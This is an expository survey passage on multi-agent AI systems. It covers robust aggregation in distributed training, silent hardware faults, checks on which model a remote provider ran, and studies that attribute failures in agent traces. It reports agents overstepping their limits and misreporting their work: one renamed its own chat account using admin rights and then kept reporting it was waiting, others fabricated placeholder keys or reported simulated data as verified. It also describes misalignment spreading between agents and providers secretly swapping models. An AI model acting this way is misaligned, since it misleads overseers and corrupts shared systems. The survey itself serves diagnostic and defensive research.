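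The warning worked against messages that contained an explicit request to copy them. It would probably do little against the false statements that Xie and colleagues tracked through six agent frameworks, because those looked like ordinary information and contained no such request. Agents can also change gradually without any suspicious message. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour in repeated three-player games, and that repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse. It worked better to reinforce traits the model already had.

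A model that resists one kind of group failure may not resist others. Sonnet 4.6 was immune to harmful messages in these experiments, but it was one of the two worst models at handling the conflict over programming languages.

### Newer models coordinate better

Anthropic's experiments also show rapid progress. Groups of up to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a fantasy game. The 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still had most of their changes accepted. All of the games were bad, even those built by groups that coordinated more smoothly.

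In another test, 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison is skewed towards the group because it used about four times as many tokens and could search more of the code. In the code that both searched, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared in both lists, so the two methods together found more than either did alone.

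By November 2026, much larger groups were doing demanding work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Formal proofs suit large groups because a computer can check each step and reject wrong ones. This gives the team a reliable test oracle, which it would not have when processing an insurance claim.

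In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated environments, with tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as the team grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

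No remedy worked in every case. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, while preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders. A shared ordering service could enforce that rule on every company's agent, but a leader needs an authority that all the companies accept, and an open environment has none.

### From copies of one model to mixed populations

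Anthropic's August experiments used copies of one model, often with identical instructions and no history. This setup can show that a failure is possible, and it resembles that of a company running hundreds of copies of one agent. *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that Anthropic has seen four of five classic collective failures, which include overuse of shared resources and free riding, in its own internal systems. These failures therefore also occur outside artificial tests, though still under a single owner.

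The results are much weaker evidence of how often failures would occur in a mixed population. Different models and histories would probably make duplicate names and simultaneous requests less common, as Anthropic expects. However, models from different developers make many of the same errors on fixed questions, so variety will not remove the problem.

Mixing models could also make some outcomes worse. The truces between Mythos 5 agents required all three to stop fighting, so a single Opus 4.6 agent that kept fighting could prevent one. Resistant agents would, however, slow the spread of ideas. If half of the agents that a compromised agent meets are immune, a transmission rate of 55% falls to about 28%, and the agent needs to meet about four others instead of two for the idea to keep spreading. This assumes that agents meet at random. If the resistant agents all belonged to one company, they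 would protect that company far better than its partners.

Researchers could measure such effects by replacing one copy at a time with a different model and repeating the run. An insurer could similarly test its own agents against several models that play the repairer. These stand-ins could only approximate the harness, instructions and commercial interests of the repairer's real agent.

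## Training and running models on machines no single party controls

The failures described so far occurred in agents whose models ran as their developers intended. But training can also go wrong, and a remote machine may run a different model from the one its owner promised. These risks are greater when the machines have several owners. For example, insurers might jointly train a model to assess damage, and one might then rent a stranger's computer to run it.

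### Combining many updates into one

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, a computer uses some examples to calculate how to change every parameter so that the model does slightly better on them. This list of changes is called an update. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (Wei and Liu, 2024) describes federated learning, in which training proceeds in rounds. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants, who train it on their own data and return their updates for the server to combine. The insurers' claim files would stay on their own computers.

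The simplest way to combine updates is to average them. Suppose nine of ten insurers propose raising a parameter by 1, and the tenth, because of a broken chip or bad intent, proposes −91. The average is

(9 × 1 − 91) / 10 = −8.2.

The parameter moves in the wrong direction, by more than eight times the correct distance. The median, the middle of the sorted values, stays at 1.

A participant that knows the other updates can make the average equal any target t by sending 10t − 9. Giving a suspicious participant a smaller weight doesn't help, because it can send a larger number. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that no rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights tolerates even one Byzantine participant.

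### Rules that resist outliers

A real update contains millions or billions of numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the median for each parameter separately. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which removes the highest fraction β of the values and the lowest fraction β for each parameter, then averages the rest. With β = 0.1, it would drop the −91 and one of the 1s, leaving an average of 1.

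Handling each parameter separately can produce a combination that nobody proposed. If three insurers send the updates (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the average is (1, 1, 1), but the median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change.

Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, selects one whole update. As *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes it, Krum takes n updates, up to f of them Byzantine, adds up the distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and picks the update with the lowest total. It needs n to be at least 2f + 3. In the example with ten insurers and one faulty update, each honest update has a total of 0 and the faulty one has 7 × 92 = 644. The drawback is that Krum ignores the other nine participants' work in that round. It also has to compare every pair of updates, so the computation grows with the square of their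 number.

These rules come with proved limits. Suppose m participants have k examples each and a fraction α of the participants is faulty. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves that the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

α/√k + 1/√(mk),

leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 participants, 10,000 examples each and a tenth of them faulty, both terms are 0.001. Adding participants until there are 10,000 shrinks the second term to 0.0001 but leaves the first unchanged, so a larger group cannot dilute a fixed share of faulty members. The median has an additional error of 1/k but works under weaker assumptions about the data.

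According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of both coordinate-wise rules can also grow with the square root of the number of parameters if the only assumption is a limit on how much honest updates vary in any direction. With a million parameters, the error can be up to 1,000 times that of the best possible rule.

For a slightly modified Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound that holds whenever fewer than half the participants are faulty. The squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, where

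κ = 6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

With ten participants, κ is 6.75 if one is faulty and 18 if four are. The bound permits only a small error when honest participants nearly agree, because κ then multiplies a very small number. If their data differ, the permitted error is large even when few participants are faulty.

### When the minority is honest

Suppose five insurers send updates of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 because two of them work in a region with frequent hailstorms. The average is 4, so those two insurers have some influence, but the median is 0. Krum with f = 1 also picks 0, since each 0 has two identical neighbours, while each 10 has one identical neighbour and one at a distance of 10. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end gives 3.3, and one that removes two gives 0. If the combined update is 0 in every round, the model may never learn to assess hail damage.

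No formula that uses only the five numbers can tell the two cases apart, because two attackers could send exactly the same pair of 10s. The insurers would need other evidence, such as genuine hail claims on which to test the model before and after applying the disputed updates.

Attackers can also exploit differences between honest updates. If these range from 0 to 10, an attacker that always sends 0 never looks like an outlier but still pulls the model towards ignoring hail.

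### Peers without a central server

A central server gives everyone the same new model. Without one, each peer combines the updates it receives, and a faulty peer can send different updates to different recipients. Suppose four honest peers send 0, 0, 10 and 10 to everyone, while a fifth sends 0 to two of them and 10 to the other two. Two honest peers calculate a median of 0 and the other two a median of 10. All four applied a robust rule correctly, but their models now differ. To prevent this, peers need a shared record of all updates, signed messages they can compare, or an agreement protocol, which needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones if messages are unsigned.

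Peers in a large network may also receive data from only a few neighbours. If a tenth of all peers are faulty and each honest peer has three randomly chosen neighbours, about 2.8% of honest peers will have mostly faulty neighbours. The median can then fail for those peers, even though few peers in the network are faulty.

### Hardware faults inside one company

Some of the most detailed records of faults in AI systems come from training runs at single companies. They show how often machines fail even when nobody acts maliciously. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on models it trained on about 16,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), lists 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The GPUs worked in lockstep, so one failure could force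 the whole job to restart, but Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 GPUs.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that, in later runs at Meta, a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a full restart to take up to ten minutes, which would leave only eight minutes in every 18 (44%) for training.

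Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts and the others carry on. The recovering group copies the current model from the other groups and sends an update of zero for the step it missed, after which its parameters match theirs. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the interruption from ten minutes to three, which raises the useful share to 80%. They found no significant loss of model quality, but they extrapolated this from experiments with 256 GPUs.

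Operators have little evidence for choosing among such recovery methods. *FailBench* (2026) reports that no earlier study had compared them across training architectures on the same cluster. It pairs seven architectures with eight recovery methods, but on only eight GPUs. It can therefore show which architectures stop when a machine crashes, but not how much time a large run would lose with each method.

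### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong number without any error signal, is harder to notice than a crashed GPU. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical problems, 5.5% of the total, and traced them all to seven machines. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

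Silent faults take much longer to trace than faults that make a job hang. When a job hangs, Meta's diagnostic software maps which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to its end in under five seconds. In a test with about 1,500 injected failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Investigations of numerical problems took several hours to several days. Engineers now look for defective machines by running the same short training job on many of them, with every source of randomness removed, and comparing the results.

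Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of this defect. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. Healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference came from the defect. The errors changed a single update by at most 5.1% of its size. During training from scratch, the loss (the error measure engineers usually watch) looked the same on every machine, but the parameters drifted away from the correct ones. One machine ran for 450 steps before its first error.

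A defective machine can change a model's parameters without making the model worse. When Ma and colleagues adapted an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions, the results from most defective machines differed from the correct ones no more than if they had shuffled the training data. But on one defective machine, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model scored 0% on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Each defective machine trained its model alone, so the effects were probably stronger than they would be in a run with thousands of healthy machines.

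Ma and colleagues tried checksums, extra sums that should reveal a wrong multiplication, but these did not detect the errors reliably. They recommend repeating part of the work on another machine. At each step, a spare copy of the model could process the same examples as a different participant, so the two updates could be compared. With 20 participants, this would add about 5% to the computing and check each participant once every 20 steps on average.

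Detectors that need less computation miss some of the errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a detector on two small models with errors injected deliberately. The detector caught 71% of the errors in one model and 63% in the other, but only 43% and 41% when ten numbers were wrong. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. At Meta's pace of about 20 seconds a step, that rate would produce around 19 false alarms a week, while Ma and colleagues cite a Google estimate of one real corruption every week or two. The detector would still be worth using, because repeating a step after each alarm would take only about six minutes a week. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing the latest step after an alarm effectively limits the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

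### Models trained over the internet

Meta owns all its machines, so it can inspect and replace any of them. Other projects train models over ordinary internet connections, on computers that belong to scattered volunteers or companies. Examples are INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained at up to 14 sites at a time, and Psyche Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters. Only approved participants could join either training run.

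*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter model of the same name on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run. Each participant needed at least eight advanced GPUs and held a full copy of the model. In each round, participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed to less than 1/146 of their original size. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 per round.

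The run was designed to have more participants than it needed, so a spare could quickly replace one that left. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and at most 20 could contribute. When participation fell in the middle of the run, the team extended the training schedule.

A validator decided whose updates counted. It applied an update to the model and measured whether the loss fell on a small sample of data. It also compared how much the update helped on the data assigned to that participant and on other data. An update that helped more on the other data got a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. Finally, the system scaled the updates relative to their median size. In the earlier example, this would shrink the −91 to −1, and the average would be 0.8 instead of −8.2.

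Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was released in 2023. This shows that training over the internet can produce a competent large model, but not one close to the best models of 2026.

Pluralis Research completed a run on much weaker hardware in July 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as a conventional data centre, and its loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

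Few of these machines could have held the whole model, so the system divided it into seven stages and assigned each machine to one stage. Separate programs called trainers passed every example through one machine per stage. The trainers kept the intermediate results and skipped machines that stopped responding, so little work was lost when a machine left. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged their parameters. A machine that was too slow dropped out of that round, and one that failed two of its last three rounds shut itself down. The shutdown rule matters because the operator could not log in to a contributor's computer and stop it.

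New machines also had to join in stages, because the copy of the model they downloaded was already out of date and would have made the average worse. For 400 steps, they received averages without contributing to them. For another 100, they processed real examples, but their parameters were still left out of the average. In experiments with a smaller model, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, and recovered once the system removed the failing ones.

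Both runs still depended on central parts. Covenant-72B relied on its validator and on one company's cloud storage. In the Pluralis run, only the operator's machines did the averaging, because a contributor that left partway through would have spoiled part of the result. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

The 607 departures are good evidence that such a system can tolerate crash faults, but little evidence of how it handles Byzantine ones. The Pluralis run combined parameters by weighted averaging, which a single false contribution can distort, and relied on a gatekeeper to verify each newcomer's software. Covenant-72B had stronger defences, but its validator could judge whether an update was useful only by testing it on data that somebody had chosen. If those data contained no hail claims, an update that improved the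 model's handling of them might score badly.

### Checking which model a remote machine ran

Volunteers can also share the work of running a finished model. In BigScience's *Petals*, each computer loads part of a model and passes its results to the next. The network generates up to six tokens a second with Llama 2 70B, fast enough for a chatbot. A user has to trust every computer that handles the request, just as an insurer that rents a model from an unknown provider has to trust that provider. The provider might save money by running a smaller model or rounding the model's numbers more coarsely, or might add a hidden instruction to recommend a certain repairer.

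The most direct check is to repeat the computation, which requires an insurer to have its own copy of the model and a machine it trusts. Checking is faster than generating, because the insurer already has the answer and can process all its tokens at once instead of one after another. The insurer can also check a random sample. If it repeats 1% of requests and the provider cannot tell which, a provider that cheats on 300 requests has a 95% chance of being caught, but one that cheats on a single important request has only a 1% chance.

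Comparing the two results is hard because different chips can give slightly different numbers for the same calculation. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. This order depends on the chip, the software version and how the model is split across GPUs. The differences can grow over a long answer until the model produces a different word, after which the two texts diverge. Ma and colleagues could require identical results only because they used the same kind of machine with software that fixed the order of operations.

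A cryptographic hash, the usual way to compare large files, doesn't work here because changing a single digit completely changes the hash. A check has to allow small differences, which lets a provider hide changes that are just as small.

### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a method from the company Prime Intellect, reduces the model's internal values to a compact fingerprint. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

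1. While generating an answer, the provider takes the values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and picks the 128 largest.
2. It encodes their positions and sizes in a formula that takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the values in that layer for the 32 tokens.
3. The user, or a checker acting for the user, runs the promised model on the same text and compares its own values with the fingerprint.
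4. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the finer digits differ too much on average.

When the provider used the promised model and prompt, at most 28 exponents differed, even between different GPUs. With a hidden instruction added to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and with a different model at least 125. The method therefore made no mistakes in these tests. It also detected a provider that used 16-bit numbers instead of the promised 32-bit ones, as long as the checker used 32-bit numbers.

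Ong and colleagues list several weaknesses in the check. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, then run the promised model only once over the finished text to make the fingerprint. Slight changes to a prompt or to the model's parameters are hard to detect. The difference between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers was so small that the check may work only if both sides use the same equipment. A dishonest customer might also search for prompts that magnify rounding errors and make an honest provider fail the check.

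SVIP, an older fingerprint method, checks faster by using a small detection model. But a trusted third party has to train that model, which wrongly flagged 4.4% of honest runs and missed 3% of substitutions.

### Cryptographic proofs and protected hardware

A cryptographic proof lets a provider show that a particular calculation produced an answer, without the user having to repeat the calculation. The provider can also keep the model secret. The user has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the provider. The obstacle is the computing time needed to produce a proof. Ong and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed about 16 minutes to prove one token from a model with 13 billion parameters, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 23 days. Most such systems also require the developer to rewrite the model in simpler arithmetic, which can make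 its answers worse.

Protected hardware runs the program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip signs a statement of which program it loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The user has to trust the manufacturer and the seal, which an owner with physical access to the chip may find a way to break. The signature also doesn't show that the arithmetic was right, so a chip with silent data corruption would produce a valid signature for the correct model and still return wrong numbers.

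The costs in this table come from Ong and colleagues' comparison on a model with 13 billion parameters, which did not include protected hardware.

| Method | The user must trust | Measured cost | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the computation | Its own copy of the model and machine | 81 ms per check, 10 KB per token to store internal values | Wrong model, prompt or precision, large hardware errors | Changes as small as normal rounding differences |
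| TOPLOC | The same | 0.26 ms and 8 bytes per token, 81 ms per check | Wrong model, prompt or precision | Slight changes, answers written by a cheaper model |
| SVIP | Whoever trained the detector | 1.7 ms and 20 KB per token, 5.6 ms per check | Most model substitutions | 3% of substitutions |
| Cryptographic proof (zkLLM) | The mathematics and its implementation | About 16 minutes per token | Any departure from the proved calculation | Differences between the rewritten model and the original |
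| Protected hardware | The chip's manufacturer | Not compared | Replaced or altered software | Wrong arithmetic, a broken seal |

### A verified answer can still be wrong

All these methods establish which computation ran, but not whether its answer was good. If the repairer's agent runs exactly the promised model and misreads a scratch as a dent, the fingerprint will match and the proof will be valid, but the agent will still quote for a new door. The insurer would only have ruled out a swapped model as the cause of the wrong quote.

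The checks also cover only the model, not the harness around it. If a provider ran the right model on the wrong photograph, a check that repeated the computation with that photograph would find no error. Verified training has the same limit, since a participant can calculate its update correctly from false claim records.

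## Failed runs read step by step

When an insurer wrongly rejects a claim even though every machine ran the right model, the trace is the best place to look for the mistake. Researchers have read and labelled hundreds of failed multi-agent runs to learn which mistakes are common and where they begin, though each label is still a judgement about the cause, made after the run.

### Fourteen types of failure

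The best-known classification is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from a team led by Berkeley researchers. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups.

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions, disobeying the agent's role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not recognising when to stop |
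| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking the work | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, checking wrongly |

One run can have several labels. The misread accident date would count as not asking for clarification, and also as incomplete checking if the assessment agent never looked at the original form.

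Three annotators labelled the same 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, annotators who agree on 94% of labels when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of (0.94 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.88. Cemri and colleagues then used OpenAI's o1 model to do most of the labelling for a collection of more than 1,600 traces.

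High agreement shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but the labels mostly describe symptoms. Wang and colleagues applied them to failed runs in which they had also located the first error. Of the 44 runs labelled as wrong checking, 16 began with a bad decision, 16 with an invented fact, six with a garbled handoff, four with a misread result and two with a defective task description. Each of these errors needs a different fix. A checker that looks up the source of every fact would catch an invented repair price, but it would not detect that the claims agent had passed on the wrong claim.

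### Naming the agent and the step

To fix a system, developers need to know which agent went wrong and when. Finding this out is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for it called Who&When, which contains 184 failed attempts to answer questions that need web searches or files. Fifty-eight come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled for each question.

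Every run has a label for the responsible agent and the decisive step. The annotators judged a mistake decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, assuming everything before it stayed the same and the later steps went right. If several mistakes qualified, they chose the earliest. They worked from the logs, without rerunning the agents.

Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. In a similar benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators who labelled independently agreed at 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale comparable to kappa.

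Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could recover the labels. It named the right agent in 53.5% of runs when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of runs, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On runs of more than 90 steps, its accuracy was close to zero.

Newer methods do better. The table combines the random baseline from Zhang and colleagues with results from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), including those for SDBL, a more recent prompting method.

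| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Whole log at once | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| One step at a time | 34% | 7% | 28% | 18% |
| SDBL | 69% | 28% | 63% | 40% |

Part of such a score can come from the usual position of the labelled steps. If most decisive steps come early, a method that always picks an early step will often be right without any analysis of the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports accuracy as the gain over a guess based on position alone.

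Some labels also don't reflect what ended the run. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the agent that coordinates the others. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark labels an agent other than the coordinator as responsible in 21 of those 25 runs, so a method can score well on them by attributing the crash to the web-browsing agent, which didn't cause it.

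Attribution can still be useful when totalled over many runs. In the Magentic-One runs, all three original methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. An insurer could use such totals to decide which agent to improve first, but not which company should pay for a particular mistake.

### Waiting for Alex Turner

Wang and colleagues use a run from a simulated software company to show how small errors combine. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited.

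For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Two of the results the agent received had shown what was wrong, but it acted on neither. Restoring the agent's memory would have removed its false belief that Alex had the question, but would not have undone the name change in the chat system.

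### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

In their main study, published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues traced 95 other failed runs from the first error to the final result. Eighty-eight came from Who&When and seven from the MAST collection. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a record with 38 fields, including where the error began, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it and whether anyone responded. Each step in the record had to cite a specific place in the trace so that a reader could check it.

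In the Who&When runs, errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. The most common origin, in 42% of all 95 runs, was a wrong decision made with adequate information. Another 26% began with a fabrication. For instance, some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of an access key, and the tool reported success. In a fifth of the runs by generated teams, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task at the start, so the agents never worked on the real question.

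Agents often had the information they needed to notice the error. In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained contradicting evidence before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

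In 29 runs (31%), an agent or tool flagged a problem. Agents retried or replanned in many of the failed runs, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. For example, if the assessment agent notices that a claim has stalled and requests the policy again, it will still find no cover for 7 March.

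For the same reason, restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The figure of 35 is probably still too optimistic for an insurer to rely on, because in 92 runs the agents changed nothing in a shared or outside system that would have needed undoing.

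According to the same records, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits could have caught it in 67%. These percentages are based on judgements about what each check would have caught, because nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. They also don't measure how many false alarms the judge would raise in runs that were going well.

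### A pipeline that starts with a wrong answer

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) also found that early errors matter most. Barrak ran a planner, an executor and a critic in sequence on 673 multiple-choice questions, using eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, and concludes that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure.

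The "plan" here was a first answer to the question, from A to E, which the other two agents could keep or change. The rule for assigning blame also favours the conclusion, because it counts the planner as at fault whenever all three agents are wrong, even on questions that all three would have got wrong on their own. Gemini's error rate on one set of exam questions was 7.4% as planner and 7.6% when it answered alone, so the measure mostly reflects how hard the questions were for the model.

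Later agents could also correct a wrong first answer. When GPT-4o was the planner on the same exam questions, its first answer was wrong 213 times out of 526, but the published accuracies imply that the final answer was wrong only 84 times. The result supports using a strong model for the first step. But it is weak evidence about real plans, because they divide up work and can be faulty without containing a wrong answer.

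### What the labels leave uncertain

Nearly all of these collections contain only failed runs, so they cannot show whether a labelled mistake is more common in failures than in successes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) makes this comparison for wrong checking. The label applied to 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and to 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. If half of all runs fail, a GPT-OSS-120B run with this label has a 65% chance of being a failure, only somewhat higher than the 50% chance for a run picked at random. The 72% figure for contradicting evidence has no such comparison. Such evidence might be just as common in successful runs, where the agents paid attention to it.

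Many of the runs are also old. The generated teams in Who&When used GPT-4o, and the models in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* include GPT-4, Claude 3 and CodeLlama. Models from late 2026 may well notice more of the evidence available to them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current systems make each mistake.

In the study of 95 runs, a model labelled the runs, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far people would agree with its labels. The model rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 96 records it completed. They left out one of the 96 because its final answer was correct. Other models might have labelled the runs differently. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges assigned different causes to the same failures even when given identical inputs and definitions. The finding about the content filter is more reliable because it came from a simple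 text search.

The human labels in Who&When allow a partial check of the model's work. The model placed the start of the error within one step of the human-labelled decisive step in 59% of the 88 runs. In 37 runs it placed the start earlier than the decisive step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption behind that step. The two labels can differ because the model marked the first deviation, which may have been harmless on its own, while the human labels mark the decisive step. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so correcting the first one might not have saved the run.

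These collections also mainly cover systems with one owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that have separate owners and private information. Some failures in MAST, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot happen when agents have no shared history. Others change meaning because an agent can be loyal to its owner by doing something that is a failure for another owner. If the repairer's agent doesn't tell the insurer its lowest price, this would count as withholding information under MAST, though the repairer would consider it part of negotiating.

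### Replaying a run with one step changed

A replay can test a suspected cause directly. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a procedure for an agent in an environment that always responds to the same actions in the same way. Applied to the misread date, it would work like this:

1. The tester repeats the recorded actions up to the suspected step and checks that every result matches the original exactly.
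2. The tester replaces one action, so that the claims agent records 3 July instead of 7 March.
3. The same agent continues on its own from there, five times.
4. As a placebo, the tester puts the original action back and lets the agent continue another five times.
5. The difference between the two success rates is the estimated effect of the correction.

If four of five corrected runs succeed and one of five placebo runs does, the estimated effect is 60 percentage points. But five runs per group is a small sample. If the correction did nothing and five of the ten runs succeeded, at least four of those successes would fall in the corrected group by chance about 10% of the time.

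The placebo is necessary because rerunning a task often changes the result even without a correction. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings in *Repair or Resample?*, and more than half of the 162 repeats failed. A failed run that succeeds after a correction might therefore have succeeded without it.

Luan and colleagues also collected 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks. Restarting each task, with up to three attempts, gave an accepted answer for 6.9% of them. In one case, an agent asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve guessed the accepted figure of 30% and said it had not found the data. The researchers then replayed each run up to a suspicious step and gave the agents an instruction that addressed the problem there. This repaired 20.15% of the failures in a single attempt, compared with 3.73% when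 they intervened at a random step. The experiment did not separate the effect of choosing the step from the effect of writing a specific instruction.

Replay can also correct the natural mistake of blaming the step in a trace where the damage happened. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it. For example, a payment tool may send money because of an approval ten steps earlier.

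Changing one step at a time can't identify the cause when either of two mistakes would have been enough to make the run fail. Suppose the claims agent misreads the date and the assessment agent opens the wrong policy. Correcting either mistake alone still leads to a rejection, so neither appears to matter. Shah uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of other changes. In an artificial model where two steps acted together, the method assigned them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned an irrelevant step almost none. Shah tested the method only on artificial models.

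Researchers can also start with a successful run and insert an error. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failures that its developers made this way, keeping only the errors that turned success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is nearly solved for the benchmark's single-agent runs, so it uses only the multi-agent runs as a test.

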